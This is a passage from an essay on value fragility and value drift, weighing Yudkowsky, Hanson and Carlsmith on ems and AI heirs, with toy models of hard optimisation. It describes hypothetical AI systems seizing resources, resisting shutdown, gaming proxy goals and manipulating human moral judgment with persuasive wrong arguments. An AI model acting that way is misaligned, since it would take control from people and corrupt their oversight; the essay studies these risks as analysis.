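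The two men differ partly about how bad the default outcome is. Hanson would accept strange descendants, so he sees little reason to run the risks of control. Bostrom's case for control depends on the default being a disaster, and he says nobody knows whether it would be. A government that limited only the fastest and most wasteful forms of growth would take less risk than one that tried to fix everyone's values, and it could wait for better evidence before doing more. But waiting is risky if minds copy themselves monthly, because a type barely noticeable after eight years could make up half the population eleven years later.

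## How much is lost when values are inherited imperfectly

The importance of value drift depends on how much worse a small change in values would make the future. If heirs who kept nine-tenths of human values would make a future nine-tenths as good, people could tolerate a fair amount of copying error, editing and selection, but almost any drift would be too much if those heirs would make a future worth nothing.

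Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a view close to the second. In *Value is Fragile*, he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. Writers on AI call this the fragility of value, and usually state it as the claim that a future optimised for slightly wrong values would lose most of its worth.

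Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings unlike us, with pleasures and projects he could never understand. But he thinks such a galaxy would come about only if somebody wanted it, and that the wish for a varied and growing future is itself a human value.

### Everything but boredom

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find the best experience it could create and repeat it until the end of time. Suppose that experience is an hour in which a father teaches his daughter to swim. Each copy of that hour would contain love, pride and learning, but the galaxies would contain only these copies, and no daughter would go on to learn anything else.

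He gives two similar examples. A mind might want the feelings of discovery and friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or had any friends. Or it might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so that nobody would be there to enjoy them. He isn't sure the second case is possible.

One objection is that any intelligent mind would develop boredom, because exploring is useful. Yudkowsky replies that usefulness justifies only a limited amount of exploring. Someone who moved to a new town and cared only about good dinners might try twenty restaurants and then eat at the best one every night for life. Most people would get tired of eating there, because they want novelty for its own sake.

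He says there is more than one way "a single blow" could destroy all value, but he doesn't say that every loss would do so.

### Why hard optimisation magnifies small differences

Suppose a hospital pays surgeons according to how many of their patients are alive thirty days after an operation. A small bonus leads surgeons to wash their hands more carefully, and more patients recover. If the bonus is enormous, they refuse the sickest patients and keep dying ones on ventilators until day 31. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody tries hard to maximize it.

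In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith describes how slightly wrong values could lead to a future worth very little. Two slightly different sets of values rank most ordinary options alike. But a superintelligence would search a far larger range of options, and the one that scored highest on the slightly wrong values might be no better, by the right ones, than an option picked at random. Since a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to most people, they should expect to be disappointed. Carlsmith notes that the argument isn't tight, because it doesn't explain when or why the two rankings would diverge.

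Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give a simple example involving an AI that controls two switches on a railway. People score the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, at 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and at 0 if both turn and crash. The AI agrees about the first three outcomes but scores the crash at 1. In one standard model of optimisation, the chance of each outcome is proportional to

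e^(k × the AI's score)

where k is the AI's optimising power. With k at 0, all four outcomes are equally likely and the average human score is 0.5. With k at 1, the average is still 0.49. With k at 10, the trains crash 70% of the time and the average falls to 0.26. With k at 50, they crash 99% of the time. The AI's values are the same throughout, and only its power has changed.

Cross and colleagues also prove a more general result. If a test of an AI's values allows any error at all, some set of values will pass it and still lead to the worst possible outcome under unlimited optimisation. Their proof takes the correct values and adds a narrow spike of approval at the worst state of the world. They acknowledge that such values are unnatural and that the proof shows only that such values exist. A faulty em of the surgeon is unlikely to keep everything he values and also want train crashes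 above all else.

### Ten goods and a fixed budget

A more natural mistake is to leave something out. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, such as joy, knowledge, friendship and variety, and an heir has 100 units of resources to divide among them. Each unit of resources produces one unit of any ingredient. All ten matter equally by the original human standard, so the best plan is to spend 10 units on each. The heir ignores variety and spends about 11.1 units on each of the other nine.

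How much this costs depends on how the goods combine. Suppose first that value is their geometric mean:

value = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

The best plan scores 10. The heir scores 0, because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero. Now suppose instead that value is the sum of their square roots:

value = √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₁₀

The best plan scores 10 × √10, or about 31.6. The heir does the same thing in both cases, and here scores 9 × √(100 ÷ 9) = 30, about 95% of the best result.

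The table compares several ways of spending the 100 units, as a share of the best possible result.

| How the heir spends 100 units | Geometric mean | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on each good | 100% | 100% |
| 11.1 on each of nine goods, nothing on the tenth | 0% | 95% |
| 11.1 on each of nine goods, 0.1 on the tenth | 69% | 96% |
| 100 on one good, nothing on the others | 0% | 32% |

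Under the geometric mean, devoting a thousandth of the budget to variety raises the result from zero to 69%. Errors that weaken a motive may therefore be much less serious than errors that delete it. For example, an em with only a weak love of variety would be a far better heir than one whose employer had removed that love.

But caring about all ten goods isn't always enough. Suppose an heir adds up the amounts, counting each unit of joy as 1.01 and each unit of anything else as 1. It would spend everything on joy, as in the last row of the table. Cross and colleagues prove that an heir that wants more of every good will waste nothing, but could prefer any outcome in which more of one good means less of another. In one of their examples, a restaurant AI values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction, but might serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction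 completely. An heir would have to inherit how people trade goods off against each other, as well as the list of goods.

### Which formula is closer to the truth

Real value probably shares features of both formulas. Consciousness seems to multiply the other goods, since many people think that friendship and discovery would be worth nothing if nobody experienced them. Music seems to add to them, since a civilisation without it would be poorer but hardly worthless. Variety is harder to classify. Losing boredom would remove almost all value if repeated copies of the swimming lesson add nothing, but little if the millionth copy is as valuable as the first. A mixture would fit Yudkowsky's qualification that only some losses are fatal.

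The loss also depends on how quickly extra resources become less valuable. If the value of each good grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, the heir partly makes up for the missing good by producing more of the others. If extra units never lost value and all the goods were equally worthwhile, ignoring one would lose nothing. But if one good were worth a thousand times as much per unit as any other, an heir that ignored it would lose 99.9% of the possible value.

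How much is lost when a value is left out depends partly on how low that value can fall. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot whose goal covers only some of the things its designer cares about. Because resources are limited, if the robot settles on a final plan, everything missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible level. They point out that this result may not be bad. Variety can't fall below zero, but if the missing item is freedom from suffering, the lowest level could be horrific.

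In one of their examples, the designer of a content recommendation system wants advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, diverse content and a healthy community, but gives the system only the first two as goals. The designer gains at first, so anyone judging the system by its early results would approve it, but the later losses are larger than those gains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the designer can keep gaining by updating the goal at regular intervals, as long as the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly between updates. For example, someone who noticed variety disappearing could ask for more of it. Much of the danger therefore comes from giving an heir a fixed goal that no one can correct.

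### Are other humans just as dangerous?

The argument from hard optimisation also applies to human heirs, as Carlsmith argues in *An even deeper atheism*. Some of his friends would be content with a future that repeated one perfect experience, or with wonderful lives inside machines that simulate experiences. If they still thought so after reflection, a future under their control would, by Yudkowsky's standard, be about as worthless as one full of paperclips. Even similar values could lead to very different futures if the people who held them had unlimited power. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who want above all to reduce suffering, might prefer it empty.

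People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but that claim needs a separate argument. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think an AI that reflects on its values could end up with almost any values, because its mind will be a tangle of drives and because reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values. Carlsmith points out that human minds are tangled too. Many human desires are also selfish, so even two people with identical personalities could want incompatible things, each for themselves.

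The same reasoning applies within a single life. Someone who reads a book or falls in love may want slightly different things afterwards. If slight differences in values are enough to ruin the future, nobody could trust even their own future self, and each person would have to conclude that only their present self could safely rule the universe. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism because it means distrusting even human values, which Yudkowsky still trusts.

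Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he thinks the values of a great many humans would lead to a much better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to explain why small differences between people's values wouldn't ruin the future, and then ask whether the explanation also applies to ems and AI systems. It often would for ems, since the values of the surgeon's em might still be closer to his after a year of drift than his neighbour's are. But AI systems could differ from people much more than people differ from one another, so the explanation may not apply to them.

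Part of the explanation may be that no human has ever had total power. People have always had different values, and they live together partly because they never have to find out what their neighbours would do with such power. One reader of Carlsmith's essay added that if every newcomer with different values made things worse, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. The reader doubted that people would be better off if Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion.

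This is a good objection to treating difference itself as a harm, but the reader concedes that it might fail if the newcomers were warlike or united against humans. Carlsmith also warns that dividing power is not enough, because a world of many rival AIs could be as worthless as Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules. Agents with good values would need enough power to protect themselves.

### Does any change destroy value?

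In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Hanson responded the same day in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). In his summary, they argue that future AIs will probably contain little of value, because a mind's training reveals little about what it will want in new conditions and joyful or valuable minds are rare among all possible minds.

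Hanson objects that this reasoning would also apply to our human descendants, who will change through selection and culture. It would imply that they too will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. Some people told him that AI is different because it may change faster. He replied that culture can also change values quickly, and that the number of events a mind lives through may matter more than how much time passes.

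He also doubts the argument's premises. He thinks joy is probably common among minds, and that training surely reveals something about what a mind will want. He thinks people might have a long time to observe AIs and reward good behaviour, instead of losing all influence early.

A comment under Hanson's post compares value to a car engine. Most random changes to an engine's design would ruin it, but a competent engineer can change it safely. Similarly, fun could survive because people who love fun deliberately create others who love it. This answers the claim that any change must be fatal, but it does little to distinguish AI from human culture, since much cultural change is also undesigned. Hanson has therefore shown that anyone who fears unplanned change in AI should worry about it in humans too, but this could be a reason to worry more about both.

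### Heirs that want only so much

A flawed heir does less harm if its wants are easy to satisfy. Suppose the heir in the ten-goods example wants only five units of each of its nine goods. It spends 45 units and has no use for the other 55. If it leaves those to people with the original values, they can buy five more units of each of the nine goods and ten units of variety. This is the best possible result under either formula.

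Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences would probably have at least one open-ended preference, which it could always satisfy slightly more by using more matter and energy. Arithmetic supports this if the preferences are numerous and independent. If each has a 5% chance of being open-ended, an AI with 100 preferences has a 99.4% chance of having at least one that is, while an AI with five has a 23% chance.

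Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) that they haven't shown that AIs would have so many different preferences. An AI with an open-ended want might also decide against seizing power because it objected to the means or feared failure. But fear of failure would not restrain an AI that could take the remaining 55 units without risk.

Carlsmith mentions other values that make fragility less of a problem. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering would have little objection to a universe of paperclips. An heir that cared even slightly about what others wanted might provide some of the good it would otherwise ignore, and the table shows how much a small amount can help. But he takes seriously the worry that kindness is fragile too, since an heir might act kindly on a mistaken idea of what people want.

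### AIs that do not optimise the long-term future

Yudkowsky no longer relies much on near misses in his case against AI. In a recent comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that current technology is too crude to bring an AI's values that close to ours. He expects an AI's goals to look roughly right in training but lead to very different outcomes outside it. Near misses may therefore matter more for ems, which would start with almost all of a person's values.

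Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it optimised hard for them. He proposes building AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as resist shutdown or take over the world. Such an AI would mainly judge each action it considers and would have no overall plan for the universe. He thinks its motives would not need to be very human-like.

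Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI could still be safe if the two concepts agreed in the dangerous situations it met. People also disagree about unusual cases, such as whether planning a surprise party involves lying, but they can still trust one another with money.

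Carlsmith also compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most cat-like image possible. Recognising a cat probably requires a less exact idea of what a cat is. Image classifiers can be reliable at this even though they misclassify some altered pictures that would never fool a human. He thinks refusing to seize power is more like recognising a cat, and designing an ideal universe is more like creating the most cat-like image. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

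This is a good reason to expect small errors to matter less in an AI's rules than in its long-term goals, but the rules could still fail. People will want some AIs to pursue results over many years, such as making money for a company. An AI with a strong enough goal of this kind might find a harmful way to achieve it that no rule forbade, or break a rule that had less weight than the goal. Making the rules absolute could lead the AI to put avoiding even the tiniest chance of breaking one above everything else.

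Strange motives also make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show that narrow training can have wide effects. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman AIs with alien motives. He hopes less powerful AIs can help people find a safer approach.

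An AI that safely followed instructions would not need to inherit human values, but the people instructing it would still have to choose what kind of future to create. Carlsmith's earlier doubts about giving any one human unlimited power would apply to them too. They could at least proceed in stages and change their instructions when something went wrong, which they could not do after handing control to a successor with fixed goals.

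## Whether a change of values is a loss, and by whose standard

People who hand over the future in stages can correct mistakes only if they can recognize them, and the people giving instructions in 2150 may not share the standards of those who began in 2050. Hanson thinks standards have changed like this throughout history. He suspects that many people who fear the values of future AIs would be just as alarmed by their own distant descendants if they could see them clearly.

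### Hanson's argument from descent

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, Hanson assumes that human culture is very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail, and that cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy. He also expects the pace of technological and economic change to rise, probably more than fiftyfold, in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, even without AI. If change were fifty times faster, someone who lived another fifty years would see as much of it as 2,500 years would bring at today's rate. That is more than has happened since Plato, because change was much slower for most of that time.

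The claim that this would happen even without AI is doubtful. Without ems or AI to do the work, it is hard to see what would speed up the economy fiftyfold. Human values might still drift just as far, but probably over many centuries.

Hanson also points out that earlier people would have objected to us. We no longer worship their gods or honour their family lines, we talk back to authority, and we put romance before duty to family. He thinks most of them would have voted against the changes that produced us if they had seen them coming. Our descendants will have complaints about us in turn. In a passage from his book that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson accepts that readers who reject the em future may be staying true to their core values. But he advises them to see it from the inside first, which includes listening to the ems' criticisms of our time.

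The last step is to count AIs as family. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson uses "genes" for whatever codes for the behaviour of people and their descendants. He says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. He argues that developers give AIs tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law and inquiry so that they can share our world, and that those AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on when they help build better ones. He concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants", and that an instinct to fight them because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake.

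Hanson compares keeping minds within the human range to a ban on leaving Earth, which someone might support because settlers in space could one day outnumber the people at home. He argues that the ban would protect one place without giving anyone more descendants, since no settlers exist yet and all of them would be descended from people on Earth.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson's conversations on this subject with Grace, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Hanson told Mowshowitz that siding with your family or region tends to spread your genes or ideas, while siding with your own generation against later ones does not. Aaronson replied that evolution doesn't determine which side he ought to take. This seems right, since a couple who use contraception do something natural selection disfavours without being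 mistaken about what they want.

Hanson doesn't welcome every change in values. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he told an audience in 2024 that he was scared of cultural drift among humans. The world now has far fewer separate cultures, and less famine and war to weed out those whose customs work badly, so norms can drift in harmful directions. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says this drift seems to be one cause of falling fertility. He still thinks people should accept digital minds whose values change about as much as human values would have, even if the change comes sooner.

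Hanson therefore objects to change that makes a culture less able to survive. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalism would keep AI cultures adaptive. One reader asked why anybody would want that, when the obvious adaptation would be for AIs to cut humans out. Hanson can answer that the AIs would still be our descendants, but this answer depends on whether AIs count as descendants.

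### Which heirs count as descendants

One writer who shares much of Hanson's outlook objects that both Hanson and his opponents treat an AI as either fully our descendant or not our descendant at all. By Hanson's own definition, it should matter how many of our genes, including cultural ones, an AI carries. Developers will give AIs some values simply because they are the easiest to engineer, and an AI with only such values would not continue anyone's culture. Other values will come from influential developers, whose culture would then be passed on while most people's would not. The instincts Hanson appeals to are also selective. Women choose the fathers of their children, and men often care whether the children they support are their own.

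This reply is weak when applied to a new em, which has nearly everything its original had, but it becomes stronger as employers edit the em.

Descent from humans is also a weak reason to approve of a successor, because people can have terrible descendants. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel allows that superintelligent AIs might be our "worthy descendants" if they kept much of what is worth preserving in humanity. Alexander says in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that he would be more willing to accept successors who were conscious, lived as distinct individuals and cared about art, science and philosophy, but he doesn't expect such AIs to appear by default.

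Even then, Alexander would object if they took over by force. Suppose an alien fleet is coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably have hopes and dreams of their own. He would still want humans to win, and he doesn't think this is bigotry, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to want to survive English colonists. Part of the fear of AI is that it might harm people who are already alive, and calling the attackers our descendants would not make that acceptable.

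### Approving of the future in advance

In his Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book, Alexander criticises people who approve of all future values in advance. They reason that their ancestors were wrong to be shocked by racial equality and secularism, so they would be wrong to be shocked by whatever comes next. Alexander thinks they are picturing values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science-fiction story about a prosperous and fairly ordinary future in which rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it.

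Alexander doesn't accuse Hanson of this, since Hanson describes a future that would upset almost anybody. He is less sure whether Hanson deserves credit for not being upset by it. He asks whether people may fight for values they admit are "provincial and arbitrary". One participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* would say yes, because a person's current values aren't undermined just because human values can change.

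In an essay, Carlsmith considers whether people who worry about AI are "othering" it, that is, fearing it merely because it is different. He thinks Hanson gives too little argument for the claim that AIs will resemble us. Training an AI to fit into the human economy may not give it human values, and laws that protect people may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

He is more interested in the claim that human values will drift too, but he draws the opposite conclusion from it. Suppose that, even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants created a world that we would find worthless even if we fully understood it. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to steer human values as well as AI.

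Hanson suggests we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that almost any mind is glad of the process that gave it its values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be grateful that nobody had prevented their existence. He would rather ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they let values change. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have been glad that he hadn't stopped later people from abolishing it. But Hanson says values have changed for reasons that have little to do with argument. If the Greeks would have been horrified by us even after careful thought, it is hard to see why we should follow their example and let values change.

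Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort with steering, but he denies that steering has to be brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who follows moral rules. Nobody has tampered with Sally's mind, because she never existed. This defence covers decisions about which minds to create, but not editing an em that is already running. Carlsmith also grants that current AI training raises more serious worries about brainwashing, because it doesn't create a mind from scratch.

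Grace suggested delaying change to gain more control over future values. Hanson doubted that this would make much difference in the long run, because people learn most things by doing them. He said that if engineers in 1960 had thought about computers for twenty years before building any, they probably wouldn't have come up with much. Another forum participant hopes that people will eventually learn to judge particular directions of drift, and thinks this is worth more than ten years out of a billion. Small, reversible trials might satisfy both Hanson and this participant, but they would be hard to contain if minds copied themselves monthly.

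### How much have human values changed?

According to Lantz, Grace asked Hanson whether human values had changed that much. Hanson listed gender, family, work, religion and cosmology as areas where they had. Grace suggested that people had changed the means they used, but that core values such as experiencing happiness had stayed much the same. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

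They were partly talking about values at different levels of detail. Hanson said that someone might accept the loss of a song as long as people still liked hip hop, the loss of hip hop as long as they liked music, and the loss of music as long as they enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. He could find no principle for deciding where to stop. Values have hardly changed since the Stone Age if we describe them abstractly enough, but they change every decade if we describe them in enough detail.

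Grace's example of a bad change was AIs that want only profit. Hanson pointed out that people want profit too, and often don't know whether they want money in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make money. Grace agreed, but she was still fairly sure that a world where a number in a ledger grew and nobody experienced anything would leave out what she cares about. Hanson thought customers would pay at least 5% more for assistants and cooks with real experiences. Grace thought they might prefer the ones without. A survey could show which they prefer, though customers could only check whether an AI seemed to have experiences.

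To settle the historical question, researchers would have to separate changes in aims from changes in beliefs and circumstances. Mowshowitz argued that much ancient worship was a transaction. A Greek who sacrificed to Apollo for practical reasons would stop if he learned that it didn't work, without changing his aims. If he still wanted to honour Apollo, then worship was one of his aims. In October 2026, Hanson posed a similar thought experiment in which a large group of elites from 1700 receive today's technology, wealth and economic options and learn new facts.

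Nobody can run that experiment, but migration is a close substitute. Suppose families from one poor farming region settle in several rich countries whose values differ. If Grace is right, their grandchildren should share the same deep aims wherever they grew up, whereas if Hanson is right, they should resemble their neighbours, even in what they want for its own sake. Researchers would need to choose which values to compare, and how abstractly to describe them, before looking at the results. They would need to do the same with historical records. Gwern warns in *Narrowing Circle* that moral progress can look like a clear trend because people leave out the cases that don't fit, such as gods and ancestors, who have lost much of the consideration they once received.

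The economist Nathan Nunn finds that values vary widely around the world. He says that people learn them partly from tradition, and that such traits change slowly, so they may no longer be useful once the world has changed. This supports Hanson on one point, because people who keep a custom after it has stopped being useful probably value it for its own sake. But it counts against his assumption that values change roughly in step with the economy. If values lag far behind, they need not change fifty times faster when the economy grows fifty times faster.

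Evidence about humans would not show how AIs' values will change. Grace suspects that human values stay within limits because humans are a particular kind of biological creature. If she is right, our descendants may be less strange than Hanson expects, while AIs, which lack that biology, could end up wanting almost anything.

### One society judged by three standards

In a useful test case from Alexander's review, ems work eighteen hours a day all their lives and are really happy, because employers copied the kind of people who like working that way. Suppose they are all copies of the surgeon. They are proud of their operations and joke with one another during them, but they no longer think about the surgeon's children.

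Most of us would call this a loss by present values, meaning what people want now. The surgeon would regret losing the evenings with his children, even though none of the ems miss them. But people also want others to be happy and the sick to recover, so they would find something to like in this society, and a workaholic might find little wrong with it. The ems have present values too, and would probably think our weekends wasteful. People in each society are therefore likely to prefer their own by this standard. We can still call the change a loss, but we are judging it by our own values.

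A second standard is what people would value on reflection, after more knowledge, argument and experience. This would include following Hanson's advice to see the ems' lives from the inside, which could correct mistakes. Someone who imagined a workhouse might find that the ems' days were more like those of a devoted musician. But if employers can set ems' moods, the ems will report contentment however they live. Their reports are better evidence if employers merely select people who already love the work.

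Suppose an employer had removed one em's love of the children, and someone restored it in a copy. Both ems would know what it was like to love the children and what it was like not to miss them, but each might still prefer its own life. Careful reflection might therefore leave them, and us, with more than one answer about whether removing the love was a loss.

The third standard is any values that hold regardless of what anyone wants, if there are any. The ems and their critics could both be wrong by this standard. If happiness is the only thing that is good in itself, the ems' society may be far better than ours, and Alexander concedes that it is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds. If love is good for people whether or not they want it, the ems are missing something important without knowing it. Aaronson told Hanson that some parts of morality, such as the golden rule, seem as hard to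 vary as arithmetic. Under the golden rule, it would be wrong for an employer to remove an em's love of the children if the employer would refuse the same edit. The rule gives weaker grounds for objecting to copying a willing workaholic.

If such values exist, later societies might come to know them better than we do. Lantz asks whether you would rather be sent to a random year in history or to the year a century after it, and thinks that most people would choose the later date. But they might choose it for the medicine, which would not show that values improve. The philosopher Hanno Sauer goes further in *Moral Teleology* (2023), arguing that certain mechanisms consistently drive societies with the right institutions towards moral improvement. An economy in which employers could edit anyone who complained would probably lack those institutions.

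## How mixed human motives behave when power grows

People often behave well partly because institutions make them. The surgeon, for example, stays sober on weekdays because his hospital tests him. He has never lived in a world where nobody could test him, dismiss him or vote against him, so we don't know how he would behave in one. A brain emulation of him might escape those checks if it grew very rich or if its copies ran a large part of the economy.

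A faithful copy of the surgeon would inherit all of his mixed motives. He loves his children and is loyal to old friends. He gets angry when someone jumps a queue, even if he isn't in it, and he reads about octopuses for no practical reason. He wants to be the best surgeon in the hospital, and cares about this more than he thinks. He was pleased when the colleague he has a grudge against failed an exam. Some evenings he drinks after deciding not to.

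*Technology will destroy human nature*, by Sotala, quotes a list of human universals that includes empathy, cooperation and admiration for generosity, but also envy, gossip and manipulating social relations. Hare (2017) argues that human psychology evolved largely through selection for friendliness towards others. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that empathy spread because it was a convenient shortcut, since a brain can use the same machinery to picture itself and another brain like it.

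Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, suggest that harsher motives, even callousness and pleasure in other people's pain, also gave some of our ancestors an advantage in certain settings. They treat these traits as matters of degree. Many people enjoy a political opponent's minor mishap, but very few would enjoy watching torture.

### Why these motives do not form one ranking

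Someone can have many motives and still be consistent. For example, a shopper may want both bread and fruit and always trade them at the same rate. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) surveyed psychology and neuroscience and concluded that human wants are much less orderly than this.

Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed each man his chosen photograph and asked him to explain the choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give him the other one. Very few of the men noticed. Some praised the smile of the woman in the photograph they were holding, although they had picked a solemn face. Muehlhauser and Helm infer that people learn their own desires much as they learn other people's, by guessing from behaviour, and that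 they often guess wrong.

People's choices can also depend on how the options are worded, so no single ranking of outcomes can produce them all. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whom Muehlhauser and Helm cite, asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when it was described as 400 people certainly dying.

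The brain may produce such conflicts because it values things in more than one way. A habit system repeats whatever brought rewards before, even if the situation has changed. A planning system evaluates actions by their predicted results. When the surgeon passes a bar where he used to relax, he wants to go in out of habit, but he also thinks ahead to tomorrow's operation. The brain also tends to value things relative to a shifting reference point, such as what a person already owns.

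Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the planning system might contain something like a consistent set of values, which habit keeps people from acting on. This idea is less certain than it looked in 2012. In later experiments, people who got clearer instructions for a standard test of planning and habit relied almost entirely on planning, so some of the apparent habit may have been confusion about the task. If people are inconsistent even when they plan, there may be no consistent set of values to find.

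The survey also includes evidence that feeling clean changes moral judgments, but psychologists who repeated the best-known experiment in 2014 with several times as many people found no effect. A project that repeated the disease experiment with more than 6,000 people found the same effect as the original, though only about half as large.

### Limits that power could remove

An inconsistent person can still treat others well, partly because of outside limits on what they can do. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* quotes a pessimistic comment that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power, and often ends once someone becomes much stronger. If so, an AI that faithfully imitated typical human friendliness would become unfriendly as it gained power, even if nobody tampered with it.

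Plato raised the same worry in the story of Gyges, which Introduction to Ethics' *Why Be Moral?* reprints. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen and kill the king. The speaker who tells the story claims that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one.

Like equal strength, scarcity and death restrain people. The surgeon could spend his evenings ruining his colleague's career, but he would lose sleep, money and time with his children. Even the most secure dictator eventually dies, and his successor may be milder. Althaus and Baumann point out that a ruler who could upload his mind might never have a successor.

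Rulers have also always needed other people. Even a tyrant can't kill all the farmers and soldiers, because he needs food and an army. *alignment is not all you need* argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. The machines of the industrial revolution made workers more productive, but AI might replace workers, and whoever controlled it would then control most of what the world produces.

Finally, people have usually had time to adapt. According to Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per distance travelled about a hundredfold. Institutions that adapt this slowly would struggle to restrain people whose powers doubled every year.

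Removing limits wouldn't make everyone worse. Scarcity also drives people to steal and fight, and some frightened people would become kinder if they were safe. But Sotala expects the long-run effect to be bad, because he thinks these constraints made human values useful. He compares humans to viral genetic material that the biologist Sol Spiegelman supplied with everything it needed to copy itself. After 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 units to about 220, because strands that lost the parts not needed for copying multiplied faster. The comparison fits populations whose members compete better than it fits one powerful person, who might have no competitors.

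### Moral judgment in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has called for evidence on how serious "human safety problems" are, meaning failures in people that resemble known failures in AI. For example, a cleaning robot trained in a factory may behave dangerously in an office because its training did not prepare it for one. Dai argues that evolution and upbringing likewise prepared people's moral judgments for a narrow range of situations, and suspects that those judgments go badly wrong almost everywhere outside it.

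Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. May its owner shut it down? Does it matter if the owner saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere? Most people have no reliable intuition about these questions. Leaving every copy running forever isn't a safe answer, because it might use up resources that could support better lives.

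Dai thinks even a well-meaning AI could make matters worse. It might give people new powers faster than their moral understanding can develop, or offer pleasures that are irresistible to some part of their motivation, like much stronger versions of today's addictive games. An AI that searched for whatever people most approved of could end up finding flaws in their judgment, much as altered pictures can fool an image classifier. It might then present a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

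Other AIs might exploit these weaknesses on purpose. Dai expects attackers to have the advantage, because a manipulator can easily check whether its target has changed sides, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from honest argument. People with complicated and uncertain values would be especially exposed, since someone who is still working out what matters is easier to persuade than someone who wants only money.

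One critic replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly, notice that a situation is strange and slow down. Human reasoning has already coped with cities, vaccines and spaceflight. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can err in the same direction, especially when a conclusion is convenient. Cults and Nazism show that people can already mislead both the intuition and the reasoning of others.

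Another participant in the discussion trusted intuition more than reasoning. If a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, a gut feeling that killing them is wrong may be the only thing that stops its followers. I find no general rule here for which to trust, and Dai's game suggests that in some cases neither helps much.

### Does power change people or reveal them?

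The surgeon's colleagues may know him well and still not know what he would do with great power. Powerful people are a biased sample, because people who are already selfish may be keener to gain power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) by assigning power at random and letting people use it to allocate real money.

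In their first experiment, 162 students each made one decision as an anonymous leader. A leader could keep the default payments, give up 10 points so that the followers gained 20, or take 50 extra points and make the followers lose 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option to take 150 points and make the followers lose 180. This table gives the estimated chance that a leader took extra points.

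| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

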